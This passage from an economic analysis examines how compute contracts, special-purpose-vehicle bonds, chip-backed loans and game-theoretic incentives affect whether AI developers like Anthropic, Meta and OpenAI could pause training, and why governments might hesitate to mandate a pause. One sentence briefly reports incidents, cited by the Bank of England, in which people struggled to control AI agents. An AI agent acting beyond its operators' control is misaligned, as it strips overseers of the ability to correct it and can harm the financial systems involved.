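The rate rises to 13% for notes that Anthropic issues during a "Breach Period" under the agreement. At that rate, the same note would grow to about $1.90 billion in five years. Even if Anthropic issued all $42 billion in such a period, the extra four percentage points would cost about $1.7 billion in the first year, before compounding. That is small next to a $70 billion compute bill. Judging by the name, a Breach Period would presumably begin only if Anthropic broke the agreement, and delaying a training run would not by itself do that.

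Google's terms fit the argument about pauses more closely. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If a pause held revenue below a target, Anthropic could lose access to money equal to more than two-fifths of its compute bill for the year. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to missing one. Depending on that margin, even a short pause could put the money at risk, or Anthropic could pause for months without losing any of it.

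This is still far from a ban on pausing. Google could withhold the funding after any revenue shortfall, whether caused by a pause, a recession or a rival's better product. Anthropic would not be $30 billion poorer without the funding, because it would not owe Google shares or repayments for money it never received. The loss would hurt most if Anthropic had no other source of funds, but it had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its November share offering then raised $93.5 billion before fees, including the proceeds from extra shares sold to the underwriters (Anthropic, 2026).

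Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes. This condition would give a developer that wanted all of the money a reason to keep adding chips during a pause, but not a reason to train on them.

Suppliers that own shares might also try to stop a pause by voting against it, but the agreements limit their ability to do so. Amazon cannot own more than 12% of Anthropic, and Amodei casts the votes of two charities that hold shares.

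Google also supports Anthropic as a guarantor. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Google's promise to support the rent on Anthropic's data center leases in Kentucky. Such a promise, called a backstop, can give the guarantor rights to the computing capacity in return. If a long pause left Anthropic unable to pay its rent, the landlord might still get its money, but the capacity could pass to Google. The chips would then keep running for Google, which trains models that compete with Anthropic's.

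### Meta's Hyperion campus

The financing of Hyperion, a campus of about two gigawatts that Meta is building in Louisiana, could become a model for bonds issued by special-purpose vehicles. In October 2025, Meta sold 80% of the campus to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion and kept the rest. Beignet, the venture that now owns the campus, then borrowed about $27 billion through a bond that matures in 2049, which brought its debt to about 90% of the value of its assets.

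According to the March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's study, lenders want a tenant for 20 years, while Meta does not know what kind of data center it will need in ten. Meta therefore signed five consecutive four-year leases, running from 2029 to 2049. At each renewal date it can leave all or part of the campus. If it does, the venture offers that part for sale, and Meta has to make up the difference if the price falls below an agreed minimum.

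In lecture slides, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Data Centers*, wrote this guarantee as a formula:

*payment* = max(0, *M* − *P*)

*M* is the guaranteed minimum value and *P* is the sale price. If *M* is $20 billion, Meta pays nothing if the campus sells for $25 billion and $8 billion if it sells for $12 billion. The parties set *M* so that the sale proceeds and Meta's payment together can repay the bond.

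Meta could pause the training of new models without breaching these terms. In 2027 it would not yet owe rent, although it would still bear the cost of construction delays and overruns. In 2030 it would owe rent on the whole campus regardless of how it used it, and it could use the chips to serve its existing models. It could not leave until 2033.

Because of the guarantee, leaving would cost Meta the most when it most wanted to leave. If only Meta had paused, other companies would probably compete to buy a site with two gigawatts of power. But if every developer had paused for years, there would be few buyers, *P* would be low, and Meta would have to pay most of the difference. The rest of its business might also be earning less by then.

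### How much cash Hyperion has to spare

Lenders measure a borrower's safety margin with the debt service coverage ratio, the cash available for debt payments divided by the payments due. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, cites Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of 1.12 for Hyperion, so the venture has $1.12 of cash for every $1 it owes. If its cash falls by a share *f*, the ratio reaches 1 when

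1.12 × (1 − *f*) = 1,

which gives *f* = 1 − 1/1.12, or about 11%. After a larger fall, the venture could not make its payments in full without reserves or outside help. A Chinese account of the study, by 许, in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, gives the ratio as about 1.15, which would leave room for a fall of 13%.

The sums are small for a company of Meta's size. The bond pays 6.58% interest. If Beignet repaid it in equal annual payments over the 20 years of the leases, it would owe about $2.5 billion a year and have about $300 million left over. If its annual cash income fell by 20%, it would be about $260 million short each year.

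But a pause would not by itself cause such a fall. Beignet's income comes from one tenant, Meta, which owes a fixed rent however much it uses its chips. The cash could drop by 11% if Meta gave up about a ninth of the campus at a renewal date, but Meta's guarantee would then help to repay part of the debt. The lenders would be in serious trouble only if Meta could pay neither the rent nor the guarantee. Their thin margin therefore reflects their trust in Meta and is a poor guide to how they would fare in a pause.

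The venture's owners put in only about a tenth of its value, so if the campus lost more than about 10% of its value, it would be worth less than the venture's debts. A long pause across the industry could easily cause that. The owners would lose on paper, but Beignet could keep paying its lenders as long as it received the rent.

Meta pays for the structure through its rent. Beignet's interest rate was about 1.2 percentage points higher than Meta would have paid on ordinary debt, which adds about $5.7 billion over the life of the bond. Some of this pays for the option to leave every four years, but Van Nieuwerburgh puts more weight on the benefit of keeping the debt off Meta's balance sheet. Accounting rules let Meta leave out both the later leases and the guarantee because neither is likely enough to count by itself, even though Meta is certain to pay for one or the other.

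A pause could still hurt bondholders without any missed payment. When the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for Beignet and for Sopaipilla, a vehicle that had borrowed about $12.5 billion for a Meta campus in Texas. A worse outlook tends to lower the price of a bond, so investors who sell early lose money. The worse outlook also makes the next data center more expensive to finance. Bondholders who lose money this way have no right to demand that Meta resume training.

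In *Building AI on credit*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Drehmann and Eren (2026) found the same dependence on a few strong tenants across the industry. They cite a Moody's estimate that the largest hyperscalers had $1.2 trillion of data center lease commitments in mid-2026, including about $820 billion for leases that had not yet started. The hyperscalers would owe these rents during a pause too, and many of the leases would start during it.

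### Loans secured on chips

Neoclouds are more fragile than a venture with Meta as its tenant. Drehmann and Eren noted that neoclouds' chip-backed loans often have floating interest rates, so payments can rise while rental income stays the same. Chips also lose value much faster than buildings, so lenders who seize them may recover little.

CoreWeave, for example, earned about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft, according to Schmedders. In February 2026, Microsoft had the highest possible credit rating, while CoreWeave's was well below investment grade. As long as Microsoft's contracts last, CoreWeave's lenders can count on money from a very safe customer. If Microsoft let them expire, CoreWeave would have to replace most of its revenue.

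One of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract backing it. Suppose a neocloud buys chips with a five-year loan at 9% interest, repaid in equal monthly installments, and rents them to a developer for three years. When the rental contract ends, the neocloud still owes about 45% of the loan. It then has to rent out three-year-old chips that compete with two newer generations.

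A developer that paused near the end of such a contract could decline to renew it and would owe nothing more. The neocloud would then have to find another customer or cover the remaining 45% some other way. The gap between the two dates therefore does not bind the developer to keep scaling, because it makes a pause cheaper for the developer and riskier for the neocloud.

Covenants can restrict a borrower long before it misses a payment. Loans to a single project often set a minimum coverage ratio, which compares the project's cash flow with its debt payments. If the ratio drops below that minimum, the lenders can usually stop the borrower from paying its owners and keep the cash as a reserve. A second, lower minimum may allow them to declare a default. If a borrower had a ratio of 1.12 and the first minimum was 1.10, a 2% fall in cash flow would breach it. But these covenants bind the neocloud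 that borrowed, not the developer that rents its chips.

Nvidia has given CoreWeave some protection by saying that, until 2032, it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. If one developer paused and gave up its chips, Nvidia could probably rent them to somebody else. But if the whole industry paused, Nvidia might have to buy a lot of unwanted capacity while its own chip sales were falling. Drehmann and Eren noted that chip vendors also own shares in some neoclouds and support some of their leases, so Nvidia could lose in several ways at once.

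### OpenAI and Oracle

OpenAI's agreement to buy $300 billion of compute from Oracle raises the question of what happens during a pause when the intermediary is financially weaker than Microsoft or Meta. The public knows less about this agreement's terms than about Anthropic's, including how much OpenAI would have to pay for capacity it did not use.

Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity for OpenAI. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, which implies roughly $185 billion to build and equip this capacity. Oracle does not have to raise all of that itself. Funds managed by the investment firm Pimco bought about $10 billion of debt for one of Oracle's data centers in April 2026, though Pimco had sold about half of it by late October.

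OpenAI has no public credit rating, so lenders rely on the larger company between them and OpenAI. In February 2026 Oracle's rating was two steps above junk, and many funds may not hold junk bonds. If OpenAI paused for a long time and stopped paying, Oracle would still owe its landlords and lenders. Oracle could look for other customers, as Microsoft could if OpenAI failed to buy the cloud services it had promised to buy, but Microsoft would have a much larger and safer business to support it while it searched.

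This gives Oracle a strong interest in OpenAI's growth. Oracle can insist on payment if the contract provides for it, but it cannot insist that OpenAI use the computers to train a better model unless the agreement contains an undisclosed term about OpenAI's research. If OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT and paying Oracle during a pause, Oracle's income would not change.

### Who pays first

A developer that pauses but keeps paying its bills bears the whole direct cost. Its shareholders pay for compute that earns less than they hoped, while its suppliers and their lenders receive the same payments as they would have without the pause. Schmedders points out that lenders could still suffer if a big customer merely cut its plans, because several bonds might lose value together and new loans would become harder to get. That would mostly stop future construction.

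If the developer stops paying, the next company in the chain takes the loss, and the lenders lose money only after the companies in between have run out. The risk-shifting problem is therefore weaker for a developer that rents from Amazon than for one that borrows directly, because Amazon can absorb a large loss before any bondholder does.

In every row of the table, a training pause alone would breach none of the disclosed terms.

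| Arrangement | Who pays first if a developer pauses | Who pays next | Who loses last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take-or-pay compute, such as Anthropic's from Amazon | Developer, for capacity it may not need | Cloud company, if the developer cannot pay | Cloud company's lenders |
| Compute that either side can end, such as Anthropic's from SpaceX | Developer, until 90 days after notice | Cloud company, which loses the customer | Cloud company's lenders |
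| Lease with a backstop, such as Anthropic's in Kentucky | Developer, as tenant | Guarantor, which may gain rights to the capacity | Landlord and its lenders |
| Bond of a special-purpose vehicle, such as Hyperion's | Meta, through its rent | Meta again, through its guarantee if it leaves | Owners of the vehicle, then bondholders |
| Neocloud loan secured on chips | Developer, until its rental contract ends | Neocloud, or a chipmaker that has promised to buy spare capacity | Lenders, who can seize the chips |
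| Supplier notes, such as Broadcom's | Supplier, which accepts notes in place of cash | Developer, when the notes fall due | Supplier, if the developer cannot repay them |
| Compute from an indebted cloud company, such as OpenAI's from Oracle | Developer, as far as its contract obliges it to pay | Cloud company, which still owes rent and interest | Landlords, vehicles and their lenders |

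## How sunk spending changes promises between rivals

A developer that could pay all its bills during a pause might still refuse to pause because it expected its competitors to carry on. Many of the pause commitments that developers discussed in 2026 were therefore conditional on others pausing too. Sunk spending can weaken such commitments by making a company less willing to keep its own and giving it a reason to doubt that its rivals will keep theirs.

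### A game with two companies

Suppose two developers each choose whether to pause or keep scaling, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are made up and include everything a company's leaders care about, such as the dangers they would avoid and the customers they would lose. *S* is again the extra cost that past spending, debt and contracts add to a pause.

| | Rival pauses | Rival keeps scaling |
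| --- | --- | --- |
| Company pauses | 4 − *S* | 0 − *S* |
| Company keeps scaling | 3 | 2 |

If *S* is zero, a shared pause is stable because each company gets 4 and would get only 3 by going back to scaling alone. A race is also stable because each company gets 2 and would get 0 by pausing alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but will each hunt a hare instead if they doubt that the others will cooperate.

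With a stranding cost *S*, a shared pause is stable only if 4 − *S* is more than 3, so *S* must be below 1. If *S* is above 1, each company would rather scale even if it knew the other was pausing. In the earlier inequality, *B* > *C* + *S*, the benefit *B* is 1 more than the ordinary cost *C* when the rival pauses and 2 less when the rival scales.

A company also needs some confidence that its rival will pause. If it puts the probability at *q*, pausing is worth 4*q* − *S* on average and scaling is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Pausing is better when

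*q* > (2 + *S*)/3.

| *S* | Each company's result if both pause | Confidence needed to pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 97% |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | No confidence is enough |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | No confidence is enough |

When *S* is between 1 and 2, both companies would be better off in a shared pause than in a race, but each would abandon the pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the developers' situation in July. It is the only range in which sunk spending turns a problem of trust into one that trust can't solve, though pauses imposed by law might solve it. When *S* is above 2, both companies prefer the race.

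One heavily committed company is enough to prevent a pause. If a developer rents its chips by the day and has an *S* of 0, but its rival has an *S* of 1.2, the rival will scale, so the developer will too.

Companies' suspicion that their rivals are heavily committed can be enough to prevent a pause. Suppose that *S* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.25, and each company knows only its own. Four companies in five have an *S* below 1 and would pause if they were sure their rival would too. But they can be at most 80% sure, and at 80% only the 32% of companies with an *S* below 0.4 would pause. When confidence falls to 32%, no company pauses. If companies could see each other's *S*, 64% of pairs could sustain a pause.

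The stranding cost might also depend on what the rival does. A company that pauses alone can rent out its idle chips more easily than it could in a shared pause, but it loses more customers to better models. If *S* were 0.8 in a shared pause and 0.2 in a solitary one, a company would need to be 92% confident that its rival would pause too. With the two costs reversed, it would need to be 78% confident. If *S* were −0.2 in both cases, as it might be for a developer with expensive short-term rentals, it would need to be 60% confident.

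### Repetition, verification and unequal positions

The game has one round, but real developers decide again with each new model. Suppose they play it every year and *S* is 1.5. A company that abandons a shared pause gains 0.5 that year, but if its rival then scales forever, it loses 0.5 in every later year. It will keep pausing if it cares at least half as much about each year as about the one before. In general, it must care at least *S* − 1 times as much about each year as about the one before.

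Repeated interaction does less to help rivals keep their promises if a single defection can decide the race. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) warned that a company that kept going while others paused "could inherit the lead." A company that expected a lasting advantage would not worry much about retaliation.

Verification can solve the confidence problem. If one company could visibly pause before its rival decided, the rival would follow as long as its own *S* was below 1, since it would get more than 3 by pausing. But Anthropic noted that developers can hide training runs far more easily than governments can hide missile silos. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) added that no independent body yet had an agreed way to check, and that American developers were moving some of their work onto classified military networks.

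The game also assumes that the companies are identical. A pause tends to preserve the leader's position, so it may be worth less to everyone else. If a shared pause were worth 5 to the leader and 3 to the company behind it, the follower would go back to scaling at any positive *S*. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. Even if rivals believe a leader's offer is sincere, they may still think it benefits the leader more than it benefits them.

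The payoffs leave out harm to everyone else. Suppose each company that scales causes 3 units of damage to the public. With an *S* of 2.5, the two companies prefer a race, which gives them a combined 4, to a shared pause, which gives them 3. After subtracting the 6 units of public damage, the race is worth −2, while the pause is still worth 3.

### What Anthropic has promised

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. This pledge did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

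Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument concerns *C* rather than *S* and does not include compute commitments.

The policy now contains two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

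- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safety standards, and delay until it does.

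Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, where pausing alone has the worst payoff in the game. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

The word "all" also makes the second promise hard to trigger. If Anthropic had three competitors, and each was independently 90% likely to keep its word, the chance that all three would is about 73%. If a pause were worthwhile only when everyone joined, a 73% chance would be enough for a company with an *S* of 0 to pause, but not for one with an *S* of 0.5.

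In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a unilateral pause could happen immediately but that it "accomplishes much less", because it would mainly change who was in front. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Fortune reported that the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

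*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) set out a plan in which Anthropic would, on its own, give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Common limits on the rate of progress would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then among governments. The plan did not include halting training.

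Anthropic took much the same position with investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October prospectus that the company would admit evaluators but would otherwise slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. About a month later, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

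Anthropic has thus done slightly more alone than its policy required, but it has not promised to do anything costly alone for long. Its stated reasons are about competitors, so they give little support to the idea that its compute bill keeps it from promising more. But if the bill were the reason, a company preparing to sell shares would have had reasons not to say so.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

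*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, examines two ways a leader can show that she means what she says. She can tie her hands, for example by making a public threat that would embarrass her if she backed down, or she can sink costs by doing something expensive at the start, such as mobilizing troops. Tying her hands changes what she will want to do later. In Fearon's model, sinking costs does not have this effect, but it reveals how much she cares, because a leader who cared little would not have spent the money. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely if the other side does not give way.

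Buying a data center suggests that a company expects a lot from scaling, and owning one makes scaling cheaper. Both effects make it harder for the company to convince rivals that it will keep a promise to pause.

It could do so by accepting a penalty for breaking its promise. With a penalty of *T*, scaling while the rival paused would be worth 3 − *T* instead of 3, and a shared pause would be stable whenever *S* was below 1 + *T*. Each unit of penalty therefore offsets one unit of stranding cost. Anthropic's original pause pledge attempted this, but the company could rewrite it, and did. Outside evaluators may bind the company more tightly because they would have the right to publish what they found, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

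A delay that lowers a company's own payoff can work as a sunk-cost signal. Suppose the rival will pause if it believes the company's promise. At an *S* of 0.5, a company that means to keep the promise gains 1.5 from being believed, because it gets 3.5 from a shared pause instead of 2 from a race. A company that plans to cheat gains only 1, because it gets 3 instead of 2. Only the honest company would therefore gain by sending a signal that lowers its payoff by between 1 and 1.5. As *S* rises toward 1, this range shrinks to nothing.

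By this reasoning, a delay is convincing only if it hurts the developer that accepts it. In a passage that StanislavKrym quoted, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a rival that thought the delay had barely hurt Anthropic would learn little from it about whether Anthropic would pause for a year.

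A contract between developers that penalized scaling would bind them more firmly than a blog post, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Lawfare explained that a company that pauses on its own runs little risk because it has agreed to nothing, and that the risk depends on how firmly a scheme commits its members. The features that would make a conditional promise believable are therefore the ones most likely to lead to an antitrust case against the companies.

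Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on September 18, 2026, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint contains no leaked documents and relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

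### Whether building makes rivals build

Economists call two firms' actions strategic substitutes if one firm doing more makes the other want to do less, and strategic complements if it makes the other want to do more. Capacity was a strategic substitute in the example based on Dixit, where the rival cut its output by half a unit for every unit the builder added.

Suppose one company decides, for reasons of its own, to spend 10 more. If each company then offsets half of any change in the other's spending, the first ends up spending about 13.3 more and its rival about 6.7 less, so total spending rises by about 6.7. If each instead matches half of any change in the other's spending, the first still spends about 13.3 more, but its rival also spends about 6.7 more, so the total rises by 20.

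The same arithmetic applies to cuts. With strategic substitutes, if one company slows down alone, its rival expands and offsets half of the reduction. With strategic complements, the rival slows down too, so the forces that make an arms race worse could also make a unilateral slowdown more effective.

Anthropic's view that pausing alone would mostly change which company leads assumes that rivals would not slow down in response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. Both could be right if rivals speed up when the leader does but overtake it when it slows down. OpenAI has followed Anthropic on safety measures, at least. Altman promised to match Anthropic's evaluators within about a day, but admitting evaluators costs far less than idling a data center.

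*The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) analyzes how a firm should invest when it expects rivals to react. If investing makes the firm a tougher competitor and rivals would respond by backing off, it should invest more than it otherwise would, like a "top dog". If rivals would respond by fighting harder, it should stay small and unthreatening, the "puppy-dog ploy". (A firm that wants to keep newcomers out should be a top dog in either case.) So if AI companies know that their data centers provoke rivals into building more, they have a strategic reason to build less, and something else must explain the scale of the buildout.

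The big hyperscalers did not back off in 2025. Between the start of the year and October, Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2025 from about $75 billion to more than $91 billion, Meta from $60–65 billion to $70–72 billion, and Amazon from about $100 billion to about $125 billion. Spending rose again in 2026. Microsoft cut its forecast slightly that October because of late deliveries, not because of its rivals' building.

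Demand shared by all the companies could produce this pattern even without a race between strategic complements. In the capacity example, if demand grew so that the price was 150 minus total output instead of 120 minus total output, two firms choosing at the same time would each expand from 30 units to 40, even though each would still shrink if only the other expanded. AI companies also share chip suppliers and lenders.

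A change that one company made for reasons unrelated to its rivals would be a better test. Early in 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had abandoned some planned data center leases, and that Google and Meta had taken over part of the capacity. One company's retreat made room for others in the market for sites and power, as happens with strategic substitutes. But Microsoft's total spending kept rising, and a few leases are a small sample. The spending figures rule out a general retreat by rivals, but they can't establish that one company's spending causes others to spend more.

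### Who gives way when the market shrinks

A long pause or a slump might leave the industry with more capacity than it could use. Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) concluded in *Exit* that the company that has sunk the most gives up first in such conditions, although it seems natural to expect it to hold out longest.

Suppose one firm has a plant that makes 45 units and another has a plant that makes 20. Each plant costs 10 per unit to run and has to operate at or near full capacity. The price is *A* minus total output, and *A* is gradually falling. Once *A* drops below 75, both firms lose money. Operating alone, the large firm could cover its costs until *A* fell to 55, and the small firm could do so until *A* fell to 30. The small firm can therefore wait for the large one to close, and because the large firm knows this, it closes as soon as both start losing money.

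Ghemawat and Nalebuff later studied firms that could close capacity a little at a time. They found that the largest firm shrinks first, until it is no bigger than its rivals. A hyperscaler is closer to this case because it can let leases expire and stop replacing chips. The biggest builder would then be the first to cut back, however much it had spent.

But the model assumes that firms have similar costs and can cover their losses while they wait. A neocloud with loans secured on its chips might run out of cash long before Microsoft saw any reason to shrink. A pause in training would also leave demand for existing AI models largely intact, so the model applies better to a collapse in demand than to a short delay.

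### What executives say about building ahead

In the February 2026 interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel pressed Amodei on why Anthropic was not buying more compute if it expected extraordinarily capable AI within a few years. Amodei answered that a company has to reserve data centers a year or two before it knows what its revenue will be. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year. He said that if he bought $1 trillion of compute a year on the assumption that this growth would continue, and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. By his account, being wrong about the timing by one year would be enough to bankrupt it.

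Patel suggested that the extra compute would be worth having if a competitor was buying a trillion dollars' worth. Amodei agreed that it would bring some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He was willing to let a rival outspend him, at least beyond a certain point, which a company that had to match every purchase would not do.

Amodei also described how buying too much compute can leave more of it for training. In his simplified example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half to serve customers, earning $150 billion, and uses the other half for research. If customers wanted only $90 billion of services, serving them would take $30 billion of compute, leaving $70 billion for research. The company would lose $10 billion but could train stronger models. A pause in training would then idle $70 billion of compute instead of $50 billion, so overestimating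 demand can raise a company's cost of stranded compute.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said on a podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that the greater risk was building too slowly and missing the arrival of superintelligence. Meta can risk overspending more easily than Anthropic can because its advertising business would survive the loss. Discussing Meta's results with investors the next month, Zuckerberg said that if AI progress took longer than he hoped, Meta could use the extra compute in its existing business, and in the worst case would slow new construction until its needs caught up with what it had built.

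Neither man described data centers as a way to frighten rivals or make a pause impossible. They might not admit to such a plan, but the contracts also suggest they had none. Unlike Schelling's army, Meta and Anthropic kept ways to retreat, such as Meta's option to leave Hyperion and Anthropic's delayed chip orders. Companies that wanted to bind themselves to scaling would have no reason to pay for such options.

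Amodei said he had the impression that some competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet" and did not understand the risks they were taking. If he is right, those companies may have committed themselves by accident. Their chips will be just as cheap to keep running, and their bills just as large, as if they had committed on purpose, but they should be more willing to accept help getting out of the commitment.

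## Why governments may hesitate to impose a pause

A law that made every developer pause would help companies that regret how much they have committed, because none of them would have to wonder whether its domestic rivals had stopped too. But a government deciding on such a law would count losses that a developer and its owners can ignore, such as those of a cloud company's bondholders if the developer stops paying the cloud company. Those losses matter to a finance ministry, especially if the bondholders are pension funds.

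A government's *S* in the earlier inequality, *B* > *C* + *S*, could be larger than any company's. Officials may fear that losses on data centers would spread through the financial system, and the people who stand to lose money will lobby against a pause. Companies may also have planned on the state rescuing them.

### How losses could spread

Three central banks published warnings about AI finance within two weeks in November 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made stress in one area more likely to spread to others. In the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote that a fall in the value of AI assets would not directly hit euro area banks hard, but could reach them through their links with investment funds, insurers and other non-banks.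 He added that circular deals make real demand hard to gauge.

The US Federal Reserve examined who holds the debt and found that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data center developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier slices of data center debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that investors may sell more heavily in a panic because they cannot tell where the risk lies.

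S&P's change of outlook on Meta, which it extended to the vehicles behind Meta's campuses in Louisiana and Texas, shows how trouble at one company could spread. Funds run by Blue Owl own most of the first campus and funds run by BlackRock own most of the second, but as Schmedders pointed out, both depend on the same customer. An investor who bought both vehicles' bonds to spread the risk has spread it less than it seems. Suppose each bond has a 5% chance of failing. If the two chances are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If the only thing that could make either bond fail is trouble at Meta, and that trouble would make both fail, the chance is 5%.

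A large customer could set off such losses just by cutting its spending plans. A legal pause might make several large customers do so on the same day, so it resembles the event the central banks fear.

Falls in share prices have already provided a partial test of how losses in AI stocks affect other markets. Shares in AI suppliers lost a total of $4.2 trillion in value between June and mid-November, according to Schmedders. Morningstar reported that Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in a single week that November, before prices partly recovered. The Bank of England found that the effects on other markets were limited. Lagarde (2026), who heads the ECB, told members of the European Parliament that AI companies' bonds had not significantly affected government bond yields, though she expected the companies to issue far more.

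This evidence is reassuring about shares, which can fall without anyone defaulting, but less so about debt. The Bank of England thought that in a more severe shock, investors with large losses on shares might have to sell other assets too, including government bonds.

A government that declined to pause would still face the risk. The ECB saw other factors that could lower AI valuations, including worries about financing and competition from cheaper models, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). The Bank of England also listed AI systems among the dangers to finance, citing recent incidents in which people had trouble controlling AI agents. Even a finance ministry that cared only about stability would have to weigh the losses from a pause against the losses from an attack on the payment system.

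### What AI investment adds to growth

Politicians may worry more about a recession than about bond funds. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, made a widely quoted estimate of AI's contribution to American growth in the first half of 2025. Using official figures, he found that GDP excluding investment in information-processing equipment and software grew at an annual rate of only 0.1%. That investment made up 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth.

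This method overstates how much a pause would reduce growth, because those categories include ordinary office computers and software. Many AI servers also come from abroad, and GDP does not count imports. An American company that buys a $1 million server from Taiwan adds $1 million to both investment and imports, which leaves GDP unchanged. Furman himself thought that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries make up perhaps half of the lost growth, much as Yglesias argued about a slowdown.

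AI investment adds to economic growth only while it is rising. The four largest spenders expected to invest about $730 billion in 2026. If a pause made them cut this by a third, they would spend about $243 billion less, or roughly 0.8% of US GDP before allowing for imports and foreign sites. By comparison, the American economy shrank by about 4% in the recession of 2007–09. A ban on training would not necessarily cut construction by a third, since companies might still want the data centers for inference.

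### Lobbying by those who would lose

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a pause would cost 20 companies $5 billion each and would be worth $500 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain more ($150 billion) than the companies would lose ($100 billion), but each company would have a reason to hire lobbyists and hardly any member of the public would. Sunk spending strengthens the companies' reason to lobby by making a pause cost them more.

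The AI industry lobbies, but it is hard to show that spending on data centers is the reason. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Andreessen Horowitz mostly owns shares in young companies and would probably dislike such rules even if no one had borrowed money to build data centers. Anthropic, which has signed some of the largest compute commitments in the industry, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group on the other side.

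Debt may matter more because of who holds it. The AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* warns that a downturn in AI would hurt Americans' retirement plans, pension funds and life insurance. The institute offers this as a reason to limit the buildout, but once pension funds own the bonds, opponents of a pause can cite the same risk to argue for keeping the data centers busy.

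### Expecting a rescue

The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for the situation of socialist firms that overspent because they knew the state would cover their losses. In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) showed that a lender with no political motives can face the same problem.

In a simplified version, a project costs 10 to start. Good projects finish quickly, but bad ones turn out to need another 10 and are then worth only 15 to the lender, a loss of 5 overall. But once the first 10 has been spent, paying 10 more to get 15 is a good deal, so the lender pays. People with bad projects know this in advance, so they apply for the money. The lender would do better if it could commit to refusing the second 10.

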